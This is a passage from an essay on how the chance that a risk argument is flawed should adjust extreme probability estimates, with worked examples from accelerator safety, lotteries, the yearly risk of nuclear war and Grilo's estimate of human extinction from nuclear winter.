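The method can still be useful when r is uncertain, if the conclusion holds for every reasonable value of r. Suppose a report gives one in a billion and q is one in a thousand. The flaw term is larger than the report's figure unless r is below one in a million. We can ask whether the report gives any reason to think r is that low without knowing r ourselves. But suppose an argument puts the risk close to zero, q is 50 percent, and reasonable people put r anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. The overall probability is then between 0.5 and 15 percent, and an honest estimate gives the whole range. Someone who picks a single figure from that range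 to recommend a policy is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism.

Trying to be modest about r can also introduce an error. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* warns against assuming that an estimate below 10 percent is overconfident when one knows little about a subject. The true frequency could be one in a hundred or one in a million, whatever one knows. The essay's example is an analysis of the origin of COVID-19 by the group Rootclaim. Rootclaim guessed that researchers who added a certain feature to a virus would have a 10 percent chance of using one particular method, and treated the guess as strong evidence for a laboratory leak. According to the essay, the real figure could be one in 1,000, which would make this evidence a hundred times weaker.

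If we give equal weight to values of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent for r, the average is 3.7 percent. Almost all of that comes from the 10 percent value, so someone who includes a high value to be cautious largely determines the result and needs a reason for including it.

### Doubt could also lower the risk

Doubt about the argument behind a very low risk estimate can raise the average risk, even if the true figure could as easily be lower as higher, which some critics take to mean that doubt shows only that we know less than we thought. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to have made an estimate of one in a billion a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low. The true figure is then either one in a trillion or one in a million, and the average is about one in two million, or 500 times the original estimate. The average rises because the true risk can be at most one in a billion below the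 estimate but can be far more than that above it.

Even if most flaws meant that the risk was lower than estimated, the average risk across all flaws could be higher. If 99 flaws in 100 meant that the catastrophe was impossible, and one in 100 meant that its probability was one in 1,000, r would be one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high as one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection for risks in general, since they claim only that extremely low estimates should be corrected upward. If p is above r, doubt lowers the estimate, as it did for the satellites that seemed to be on a collision course. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* points out that worse tracking data lowered the estimate without lowering the danger, whereas a random push to each satellite would have lowered both.

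The essay describes a rule that avoids this problem. Engineers draw a region around each satellite that should contain its true position, and they move a satellite whenever two regions overlap. This limits how often collisions happen, however poor the data. One reader objected that with poor data most of the manoeuvres would be unnecessary. That is a drawback, but the rule shows that when bad data lowers the calculated probability of a collision, engineers need not take that as a reason to do nothing.

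### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every act whose safety argument has a tiny chance of a flaw, even when the stakes include everyone alive. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but nobody has described a plausible way for it to do so either. *Not* dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out.

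This reply is sound, but it means that a decision depends on the difference between r if we act and r if we don't. With 6.5 billion people at stake, a difference of one in a billion would amount to 6.5 expected deaths, so the two values would have to be extremely close for us to ignore it. We can't measure them that precisely, and we can treat them as equal only because we have no reason to think that either is higher. The LHC was different because published theories suggested a way that its collisions in particular could cause harm. A defender of the LHC could answer that its discoveries might one day prevent some other catastrophe, but she would have to explain how in as much detail as the critics described the black holes.

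The objection therefore restricts the method to dangers that somebody has a specific reason to suspect. *Advancing Certainty* uses the term "hypothesis-privileging" for the opposite mistake, taking one possibility seriously when no evidence singles it out from countless others. It describes this as a greater danger in the LHC debate than overconfidence.

Ord and colleagues also say that their argument uses only a weak form of decision theory, so it could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. This is less convincing, because a person can apply decision theory correctly and still reach an absurd conclusion if she starts with an absurd value for r.

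### Doubt about the method

The method applies to itself, since the paper that proposed it could contain an error, as Ord and colleagues agree. In the weighted average described earlier, 90 percent doubt about the method still left an estimate of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion. With 99 percent doubt, the estimate would be 11 times the report's figure, and with 99.9 percent doubt it would be about twice that figure.

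The 90 percent already covers every reason to reject the correction, so a sceptic does not need to go on to doubt this calculation, then the calculation of that doubt, and so on without end. A new reason might raise the figure to 95 percent, but would not require another round of averaging.

The answer assumes that if the method is wrong, the report's original figure is right. The correction could also be wrong because it is too small, for instance if one in a thousand was too low a value for r, and allowing for that would raise the result. The objection does not invalidate the method, and it makes a serious difference to a very low figure only for someone who is almost certain the method is wrong.

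### Counting the same doubt twice

The correction is too large if the stated figure already includes its author's doubts. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of an investor who knows little about a business. She thinks it has a 60 percent chance of going public but lowers this to 50 percent to be conservative. Suppose she did so because she saw a 25 percent chance that her reasoning was unsound, in which case the business would have a 20 percent chance of going public. A reader who sees only the 50 percent and corrects it with the same q and r gets 42.5 percent. This is the same as correcting the original 60 percent with a chance of a flaw of about 44 percent instead of 25 percent.

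The same thing can happen when people adjust for each other's opinions. A reader quotes an example from *In defence of epistemic modesty* in which Adam gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being true, and Beatrice and Charlie each give it 40 percent. Beatrice averages her figure with Adam's and announces 60 percent. If Charlie then averages 80, 60 and his own 40, he counts Adam's opinion one and a half times and gets 60 percent, although the three original opinions average only 53 percent.

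Another reader of that essay suggested separating three figures: what a person's model implies, what she believes after allowing for errors in the model, and what she believes after also considering the views of others who are equally well placed to judge. The full correction is appropriate only for the first. Forecasters rarely say which figure they are reporting, and some may have already raised theirs for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report the high end of her range.

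This objection greatly limits how far the method applies to survey answers and personal forecasts. A reader who does not know what a forecaster has already considered should correct only for doubts the forecaster probably missed, and perhaps not at all. The forecaster may also have allowed too little for the doubts she did consider. One reader of *Advancing Certainty* mentioned experiments in which events that people rated 99 percent likely failed to happen about 40 percent of the time.

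Double counting is less of a worry with extreme estimates. If a scientist says her final estimate is one in a billion, and that it already allows for her own possible mistakes, a reader can still compare it with the floor, qr, and ask why r should be so low. This comparison doesn't correct the estimate a second time.

### When are extreme probabilities justified?

Some tiny probabilities are reliable. Ord and colleagues cite a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. Lottery figures are robust because the tickets' chances must add up to a fixed total. If only one ticket can win, an error that makes one ticket's chance too low must make at least one other's too high. Catastrophe estimates have no such constraint, because a mistake in a safety argument can raise the probability of one disaster without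 lowering that of any other.

Even for a lottery, the figure depends on the rules. Alexander imagines a commissioner who declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, and its probability is more than one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

Yudkowsky had also written that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. A reader of *Advancing Certainty* objected that the same test would favor playing the lottery, because few people could make a million statements like "I will not win the lottery" without a mistake, and the jackpot is worth far more than a million times the price of a ticket. Another reader added that anyone who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should never give a probability below one in 100,000.

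Both treat the chance of an error as the chance of the event, which amounts to setting r at 1. A mistake in calculating Bob's odds does not make him likely to win. A third reader made this point by estimating that, if one's calculation is wrong, the chance that a lottery is worth playing is between one in ten billion and one in 10,000. A critic pointed out that even one in 10,000 could justify buying a ticket if the prize were large enough. The reader then concluded that, if the calculation were wrong, a ticket would still be worth less on average than it cost.

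Well-tested physical laws can also justify extreme probabilities, but only for a particular mechanism. The random motion of its molecules could in theory make a marble statue wave, with a vanishingly small probability. In a comment under *Advancing Certainty*, a defender of extreme figures asked whether anyone would raise this probability to 1 percent because surveys show that people are overconfident. Another reader replied that if he saw a statue wave, he would suspect an elaborate hoax in which someone had switched the arm, and he gave that explanation a chance of perhaps one in a million. The tiny figure can therefore be right for molecular motion but far too low for a statue appearing to wave for any reason. Similarly, r has to include causes of the catastrophe that the argument did not consider.

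*Advancing Certainty*, by the blogger komponisto, disagrees with Alexander's approach more broadly. He thinks a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not a feeling of confidence. He asks readers to imagine a computer working out thousands of probabilities from their model of the world, without getting tired or embarrassed. If the model gives a tiny figure, he argues, people should accept it unless they have a specific reason to think the model is wrong. He considers past mistakes by scientists a weak reason, because we can find out why Lord Kelvin went wrong and avoid repeating his error, as programmers debug code.

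Komponisto is right that q needs evidence as much as p does, but error rates in published science are evidence about q. Correcting Kelvin's mistake removes one source of error, but we learn little from that about the errors nobody has found yet. For example, after physicists repaired several known gaps in the safety arguments in the accelerator reports, critics found new ones. Alexander said in an exchange with komponisto that he expected more of today's physical theories to be wrong than komponisto did. They were disagreeing about the value of q, which does not affect how we should use q once we have it.

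The two also disagreed about Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murdering her roommate. In 2009 komponisto put the probability of her guilt at about one in 1,000, while LessWrong readers gave an average of 35 percent. Alexander asked whether komponisto could judge a thousand such cases and be wrong only once. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* defends komponisto, arguing that many of the readers had not studied the case, so their 35 percent reflected their ignorance and gave a better-informed person no reason to change his mind. *Amanda Knox* reports that she was later acquitted, after independent experts reviewed the DNA evidence. Her innocence is almost as consistent with a 5 percent probability of guilt as with one in 1,000, so this case alone cannot show which estimate was better.

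## How does it change figures that make nuclear war look almost certain?

Some writers on nuclear war have used a one-line calculation to put the chance of disaster close to 100 percent, whereas the accelerator reports put it close to zero. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that even a very low yearly risk makes a catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if the risk does not fall. If the yearly risk is a, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, which is the formula for errors over many steps with years in place of steps. At 1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent over a century and 99 percent after about 460 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it is 9.5 percent over a century and reaches 99 percent after about 4,600 years.

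Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, developed the argument in 1985. *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* describes a world with two states, armed defence and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could return from war to armed defence, as it did in 1918 and 1945. Hellman assumed that nobody would return from a nuclear war, which makes nuclear war what mathematicians call an absorbing state. He compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. If the cylinder is spun before each pull of the trigger, the player has a 67 percent chance of dying by the sixth pull and a 97 percent chance by the twentieth. Hellman concluded that a third world war was "a mathematical certainty" if the world stayed on its current path.

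This conclusion has no time limit. In *Nuclear War*, a slightly later essay, Hellman made the much stronger claim that small daily risks, such as false alarms, regional wars and drunken officers, made nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. A 95 percent chance of war over a century requires a yearly risk of about 3 percent, and a 99 percent chance requires about 4.5 percent. The essay doesn't estimate the yearly risk, and Hellman later settled on about 1 percent.

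### A prediction from 1960

The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow warned in a 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off", and he called this a certainty. But he was describing what would happen if governments did not agree to stop nuclear tests, the American and Soviet arms race accelerated, and China and several other states built up stocks of bombs within six years. He saw only a limited risk if governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons.

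No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident during the next ten years. Snow's conditions held only in part. The arms race continued and China tested its first bomb in 1964, but a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere. The 1960s were therefore an imperfect test of his prediction, and it is unfair to quote him as certain of disaster by 1970 whatever governments did.

Even if Snow's conditions held, 100 percent was too high. Snow argued that if enough states make enough weapons, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. That may be true, but it includes no yearly rate, so it cannot show that the explosions will come within ten years. Suppose a reader in 1960 expected all of Snow's conditions to hold, gave his argument a 50 percent chance of being flawed (q), and put the chance of an explosion at 10 percent if the argument was flawed (r). Her overall probability of an explosion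 would have been 55 percent.

### Does the risk have to stay constant?

Hellman claimed in 1985 that war is certain even if the yearly risk varies, as long as it stays above zero. This is right if the risk goes up and down around a steady average. Suppose one year in a century carries a 50 percent risk and each of the other 99 carries 0.5 percent. The average is just under 1 percent, and the chance of war over the century is about 70 percent, slightly more than if every year carried that average risk.

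Nuclear war is not certain in the long run if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) analyses a model in which the yearly risk starts at a given level and then falls. If it falls by a constant factor, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100 percent. For example, if the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to only 50 percentage points, and the chance that war ever happens is about 39 percent. But if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the risk levels off above zero and war is certain eventually.

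Nobody knows which of these patterns is closest to the truth. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors (Ruhl 2023), describes the apparent collapse of arms control, the war in Ukraine, and a future in which the United States, Russia and China all have large arsenals. These are reasons to doubt that the risk is falling steadily. Hellman assumes a constant risk because nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come.

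Someone who assigns an 80 percent chance to a constant risk and 20 percent to the falling risk in the example gets an eventual probability of war of about 88 percent, instead of 100 percent. Doubt about the size of a constant risk doesn't lower the eventual probability, because any constant risk above zero leads to war eventually. It only changes how soon we should expect one.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war between nuclear powers

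Most people care more about the next century than about the indefinite future, and over a century the size of the yearly risk matters a lot. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two models of nuclear war between nuclear powers, one with a yearly risk of 1 percent and the other 0.1 percent. The chance of war over a century is 63 percent in the first model and 9.5 percent in the second, so the average is 36 percent.

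It would be a mistake to average the yearly risks before compounding them, because whichever model is right is right for all hundred years. That method would give an average risk of 0.55 percent a year, which compounds to 42 percent over a century.

The estimate should also account for the past 80 years without such a war, which had a 45 percent chance under the first model and a 92 percent chance under the second. The weight of the first model therefore falls from 50 to 33 percent, and the probability for the next century falls from 36 to 27 percent. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki does not count as such a war, because only one side had nuclear weapons. Eighty years slightly overstates the relevant period, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949. Hellman starts the era of deterrence in 1955, when both sides had thousands of warheads. Counting from then would make the probability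 for the next century about 28 percent.

The record of 80 years without nuclear war is very strong evidence against high yearly risks. If the risk had been 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through those years would have been about one in 4,600. If it had been 4.5 percent a year, which would make war 99 percent likely within a century, the chance would have been about one in 40. This supports the conclusion of The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* that post-war history makes the higher figures unlikely. But the record is little help in distinguishing a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. If the two were considered equally likely at the start, it would take about 240 years without nuclear war to lower the probability of the 1 percent figure to one in ten.

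The deadlines for some high forecasts have now passed. In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Scouras reports that the 79 answers ran from 0 to 100 percent. The most common range, 1 to 9 percent, had only 18 answers, and another cluster fell between 50 and 59 percent. No attack happened. Forecasts of nuclear terrorism from the same period also varied widely. The political scientist Graham Allison and the former defence secretary William Perry each put the chance of an attack within a decade at 50 percent, while the physicist David Albright put it at 1 percent. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated a 20 percent chance each year of an attack on an American or European city, which is 89 percent over ten years.

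The absence of an attack does little to show whether Allison's estimate or Albright's is more accurate, because an event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time. It is much stronger evidence against Garwin's estimate. A reader who had given equal weight to Garwin's rate and Albright's would have lowered Garwin's weight to about 10 percent after ten years without an attack. Scouras also noticed that personal estimates tend to be either 1 or 50 percent, and suspects that intuition about nuclear war can't produce anything more precise.

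### Reading the near misses

No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but according to Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the July 2000 crash, a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. Engineers could have seen from the earlier tyre failures and punctured tanks that Concorde was less safe than its crash record suggested. Hellman thinks near misses can reveal the risk of nuclear war in the same way.

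It is hard to judge how close a near miss came to nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American sailors used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of its crew, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired it, because one of the two officers wanted to. That estimate is based on only two people, and a critic could treat the second officer's success as evidence that the safeguards worked.

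The people who managed the crisis disagreed even more. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at up to one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled that the group saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew how close the submarine had come to firing. Scouras adds that the two men may have allowed for such unknown incidents, so we can't tell whether knowing about the submarine would have changed their figures.

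This disagreement has a large effect on the compounding argument. If a crisis as serious as Cuba happens once every 66 years, which was the record when Hellman wrote, Kennedy's odds imply a risk from such crises of about 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year, or 40 to 53 percent over a century. Bundy's one in 100 implies only 1.5 percent over a century. Kennedy may also have meant something less than the unlimited nuclear war that concerns Hellman.

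Hellman's own estimate of 1 percent a year depends on the same judgment. He rejects 10 percent because the world has survived too long, and history supports that upper limit well. He rejects 0.1 percent because it would allow present policies to continue for about a thousand years and through about 15 major crises, at least one of which he thinks would probably end in nuclear war. If each crisis had a one-in-three chance of causing war, at least one war would be almost certain. With Bundy's figure, the chance would be only 14 percent, so the lower limit depends on agreeing with Kennedy rather than Bundy.

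In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) also mentions an informal poll of about a thousand people. The vast majority agreed that 10 percent was too high and 0.1 percent too low. The poll shows that many people share his intuition, but few of them could have had independent evidence about the lower limit.

### Current estimates

Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war come from three main methods. The simplest is to count past events. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* divides one year with nuclear attacks by the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, which gives 1.27 percent a year.

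Another method is to model how a war could start. In 2008, Hellman multiplied a 6 percent yearly chance of an event that could start a crisis, a one-in-three chance that a major crisis would follow, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. The result was a 0.2 to 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear weapon use. His range for a complete failure of deterrence was lower, at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which he compared to the danger of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a yearly failure rate of 0.0001 percent. He called this a lower bound because he had considered only one way for deterrence to fail.

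A fault tree extends this method to several causes, using a diagram that works back from the disaster to the failures that could produce it. For a war that starts by mistake, one branch might require a false alarm, a failure to recognise it in time and a decision to launch. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch, each conditional on the earlier failures, and then combine the branches. They can measure how often false alarms happen, but they have to guess how often a leader would launch because of one. They can still check the total against history. If a tree gave a 7 percent chance of war each year, the chance of avoiding war for 70 years would have been below 1 percent, so a constant risk that high is hard to believe.

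The third method is to ask people. In January 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29 percent chance of a hostile nuclear detonation before 2050, or 1.31 percent a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* instead averages estimates from history, expert opinion and forecasters. Ruhl reports the averages as 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. He added more estimates and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 0.986 percent a year for any nuclear war.

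The table also includes the Open Nuclear Network survey described earlier, with its medians converted to yearly rates over about 20 years. The last column assumes each yearly rate stays constant.

| Event | Method | Yearly risk | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hostile detonation | One year in 79 | 1.27% | 72% |
| Any hostile detonation | Metaculus forecasters | 1.31% | 73% |
| Any nuclear war | Pooled estimates, Rethink Priorities | 1.1% | 67% |
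| War between the United States and Russia | Pooled estimates, Rethink Priorities | 0.38% | 32% |
| Major nuclear war | Limits from history and crises, Hellman | 0.3–3% | 26–95% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Nuclear experts, Open Nuclear Network | 0.26% | 23% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Superforecasters, Open Nuclear Network | 0.05% | 5% |

The agreement around 1 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The first three rows mostly concern any use of a nuclear weapon, while Hellman's estimate concerns a full-scale war. The methods also share evidence, because forecasters know the base rate and nearly everyone uses the Cuban Missile Crisis. If that crisis was much less dangerous than Kennedy thought, several of the estimates are too high. Scouras, in *Reflections*, concludes that none of the methods is enough alone and recommends combining them.

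### How much should doubt change a figure based on past events?

A count of past events can also be flawed. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament left out the attacks of 1945 as exceptional, and those attacks may be a poor guide to how states behave when they could destroy each other. Ruhl also raises the problem of surviving observers, but he considers it a weak objection for nuclear wars that would leave survivors, and he expects that many would.

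Correcting for these doubts usually makes little difference, because r is not far from p. Even if the count of one year in 79 is misleading, most models, near misses and forecasts give yearly risks between 0.1 and 3 percent. Suppose the count has a 30 percent chance of a flaw. If r is 0.5 percent a year, the overall yearly risk falls from 1.27 to 1.04 percent. If r is 3 percent, it rises to 1.8 percent. Over a century, the overall probability changes from 72 percent to 62 percent in the first case and 79 percent in the second. These changes are far smaller than the thousandfold increase in the one-in-a-billion estimate.

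The correction is larger for claims near either extreme. The argument that nuclear war is 99 percent likely within a century requires a yearly risk that history makes doubtful, so a reader might give it a 50 percent chance of being flawed. If she takes 27 percent from the two-model example as r, her overall probability is 63 percent. At the other extreme, Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes the political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who called the probability of war between the superpowers "practically nil" because of their military deployments and the fear of escalation. With the same q and r, an estimate of zero for the century would rise to 13.5 percent.

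## How does it change very low figures for extinction by nuclear war?

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, so estimates of extinction by nuclear war are much lower than estimates of nuclear war itself. One of the lowest is in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* by Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters who was writing in a personal capacity. He put the risk at 5.93 in a trillion, or about one in 169 billion, for an average year between 2025 and 2050. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the risk over a century would be about one in 1.7 billion.

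Grilo's figure combines two estimates. One is a chain of three probabilities:

- a 1.31 percent chance each year that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22 percent chance that the war then leaves the world with too little food
- a one in a million chance that the food shortage leads to human extinction

Their product is 553 in a trillion per year. Grilo derived the other estimate from deaths in past wars. It is the chance that a war of any kind would cause extinction, 0.0636 in a trillion per year. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 5.93 in a trillion per year.

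### Would there be enough soot?

In the 1980s, scientists warned that burning cities could send enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. To estimate this risk, Grilo used Metaculus forecasts to simulate a million wars. If a nuclear weapon killed anyone, the forecasters gave a 39 percent chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11 percent chance of more than 1,000. On average, about 35 percent of the detonations in the simulation were attacks on cities rather than on military or industrial targets.

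Grilo counted a war as causing a food shortage if it put at least 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. He worked out this threshold from a 2022 study of crops. In the second year after such a war, people would have less than 1,910 kilocalories each per day, even if they shared food equally, ate all the edible livestock feed and wasted nothing at home.

Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. Simulations by Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos suggest that a city fire would burn its finest fuel within about half an hour, after which a lack of oxygen would help to limit the soot. Brian Toon and his colleagues expect much more soot. After some adjustments, Grilo got about 32 tonnes per kiloton of explosive yield from Reisner's results and 2,150 tonnes, or 68 times as much, from Toon's. At the average yield he assumed, 121 kilotons, crossing the threshold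 would take about 320 strikes on cities if Toon is right and about 22,000 if Reisner is right, which is far more than the 12,500 warheads that existed in 2023.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, did not settle the question. It includes no modelling of its own and leaves out radioactive fallout. The committee considered simulations of the climate fairly robust, but found that much less is known about how modern cities would burn, how much soot they would emit and how people would respond. Uncertainty builds up at each step from the first detonation to the effects on society. The largest of the four scenarios the National Academies proposed for future studies has 2,000 detonations. With Grilo's averages for yield and city targets, that war would produce about 181 million tonnes of soot by Toon's figure, more than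 twice the threshold, but less than 3 million tonnes by Reisner's.

Other recent work takes the amount of soot as given, so it provides no evidence about how much to expect. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations that assume 5 million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million from one between the United States and Russia. It finds that even the smaller war would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer. According to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent scientific panel will report in 2027. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the American committee wanted researchers to study extreme cases less and the range of possible outcomes more. This is sensible for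 most planning, but extinction is an extreme case, so the new research may not reveal much about it.

The soot dispute greatly affects estimates of how many people would starve, but has a limited effect on Grilo's estimate of extinction. Even if every nuclear detonation led to a food shortage, the probability of that step would rise from 4.22 percent to 100 percent, and the product of the chain would rise by a factor of 24. Once averaged with Grilo's estimate from past wars, the final figure would be only about five times higher.

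### From famine to extinction

The last step in the chain has the weakest support. Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That is a species' chance of dying out in an ordinary year, but theKEY step is the chance of humans dying out in a global famine. One reader pointed out that if humans also face a risk of one in a million in ordinary years, the famine adds nothing to it. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a famine would put them in the position of a typical species. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the risk in a famine would be no higher than one in a million.

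He had better reasons for expecting survivors. In the 2022 crop study, Australia's production of major crops and fish in the second year of a nuclear winter was 24 to 36 percent higher than normal. People would also share food unequally, so some would have enough to eat even if the world's average food per person were too low to live on.

Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 0.001 to 0.01 percent risk of extinction. Grilo considers this compatible with his own figure of one in a million because his threshold is only 84 million tonnes. But Oman's guess is 10 to 100 times higher, and some wars in Grilo's chain would produce 150 million tonnes or more.

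### The estimate from past wars

In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo used records of combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 and assumed that combatants made up half of all war deaths. On that assumption, war killed 0.3 percent of humanity in the worst year. To estimate the chance that war would kill everyone in a single year, he had to extend a curve far beyond the data. He fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years and took the median result of the 100 that fitted best.

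Curves that fitted the data about equally well gave very different risks. By Grilo's measure, 102 of them explained at least 99.7 percent of the variation, and these gave yearly extinction probabilities from 0 to 15.7 percent. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the probability by the same factor, gave 0.0122 percent. A more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, gave zero, as did the median of the ten best fits. The arithmetic mean of the best 100 was 0.132 percent, about 20 billion times their median. The figure of 6.36 in 100 trillion therefore depends mostly on how Grilo combined the curves.

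Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, told Grilo that his measure of fit was unsuitable for this kind of data and that chance has the most influence on the largest events. In Clauset's opinion, "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". The data are also sparse. The deadliest tenth of the years covered is only about 20 years, 12 of them from the two world wars. Grilo agreed that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

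In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) tried again with records from 1400 to 2000, which include civilian deaths. Peter Brecke, who compiled them, suggested a correction for missing deaths but called it little better than a wild guess. A power law fitted to almost half of the years gave a yearly extinction risk of about 0.012 percent. Fitted only to the 32 deadliest years, it gave about 9 in a trillion, some 14 million times lower.

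Grilo trusts the lower result more because a power law has no upper limit. Once deaths reach the lower number, it makes a rise from 8 billion to 80 billion as likely as one from 800 million to 8 billion, although only about 8 billion people are alive. He is also right to reject the highest results. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. But at 0.012 percent a year, the chance of surviving that long is 93 percent, so survival can't rule this rate out. By the rule of three, six centuries without extinction only limit the yearly risk to about 0.5 percent, so any lower figure comes from the shape of the curve.

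### Changing one step at a time

The table shows what happens to Grilo's final figure if we change one part of the calculation and leave the rest alone.

| Change | Yearly risk of extinction | Compared with Grilo's figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 169 billion | 1 |
| Every detonation leads to a food shortage | 1 in 35 billion | 5 times |
| The food shortage has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction | 1 in 17 billion | 10 times |
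| Arithmetic mean in place of geometric mean | 1 in 3.6 billion | 47 times |
| No estimate from past wars | 1 in 1.8 billion | 93 times |
| 1% weight on a model that gives one in a million per year | 1 in 100 million | 1,700 times |
| Power law for past wars | 1 in 3.9 million | 44,000 times |
| Median of the ten best curves for past wars | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Grilo got a figure above zero only because he used the best 100 curves rather than the best ten.

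His two estimates are more like rival models than separate pieces of evidence, because we learn almost nothing from the lower one if past wars are a poor guide to nuclear war. The arithmetic mean is therefore more suitable, but using it changes the result by a factor of only 47, much less than giving a small weight to a model with a higher risk does.

### How much does the chance of a flaw add?

Extinction would take something unprecedented or historically very improbable, and ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that this creates deep uncertainty. Grilo's argument combines forecasts of war, disputed fire science, the lifespan of a mammal species and a curve extended far beyond its data. Putting the chance that this argument is flawed (q) at 10 percent would be generous, and 50 percent would be reasonable.

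If q is 10 percent, the flaw term, qr, makes up more than half of the overall probability unless r, the probability of extinction if the argument fails, is below about one in 19 billion per year. Without the estimate from past wars, Grilo's own chain gives a probability ten times that. So if using past wars was his only mistake, his figure is much too low.

We can judge r more easily by asking how likely extinction would be after a war that caused a global food shortage. In Grilo's chain, such a war has a yearly probability of about one in 1,800. The table changes only the last step, the probability that such a war would cause extinction. The first two rows use the ends of Oman's range, and the others allow for dangers he may not have considered.

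| Chance of extinction after such a war, if Grilo's argument fails | r, per year | Overall yearly risk, q = 10% | Overall yearly risk, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 360 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 36 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 1% | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 360,000 |

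Every value of r in the table gives an overall risk far above Grilo's figure, from about 94 times to about 470,000 times as high. We can be fairly confident that one in 169 billion is too low, but the highest result is about 5,000 times the lowest, and we don't know which of the higher figures is right.

### Had Grilo already allowed for the unknown?

Several readers of Grilo's essays made a similar objection without using the formula. Stephen Clare had earlier estimated about a 1 percent chance this century of a war that kills everyone. He noted that Grilo's figure from past wars implies one such war in about 16 trillion years, which he could not believe when thousands of warheads existed and a nuclear-armed state was at war in Ukraine. Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but thought Grilo's was too low. A reader called Linch argued that fewer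 than a thousand data points can't rule out a one in 100,000 chance, or even one in a billion, that the true curve behaves differently at its extreme.

Grilo replied that human intuition is unreliable for such small numbers. This is a fair answer to Clare's disbelief, since few people can feel the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion. But it does not address Linch's objection, which is about how much we can infer from the data.

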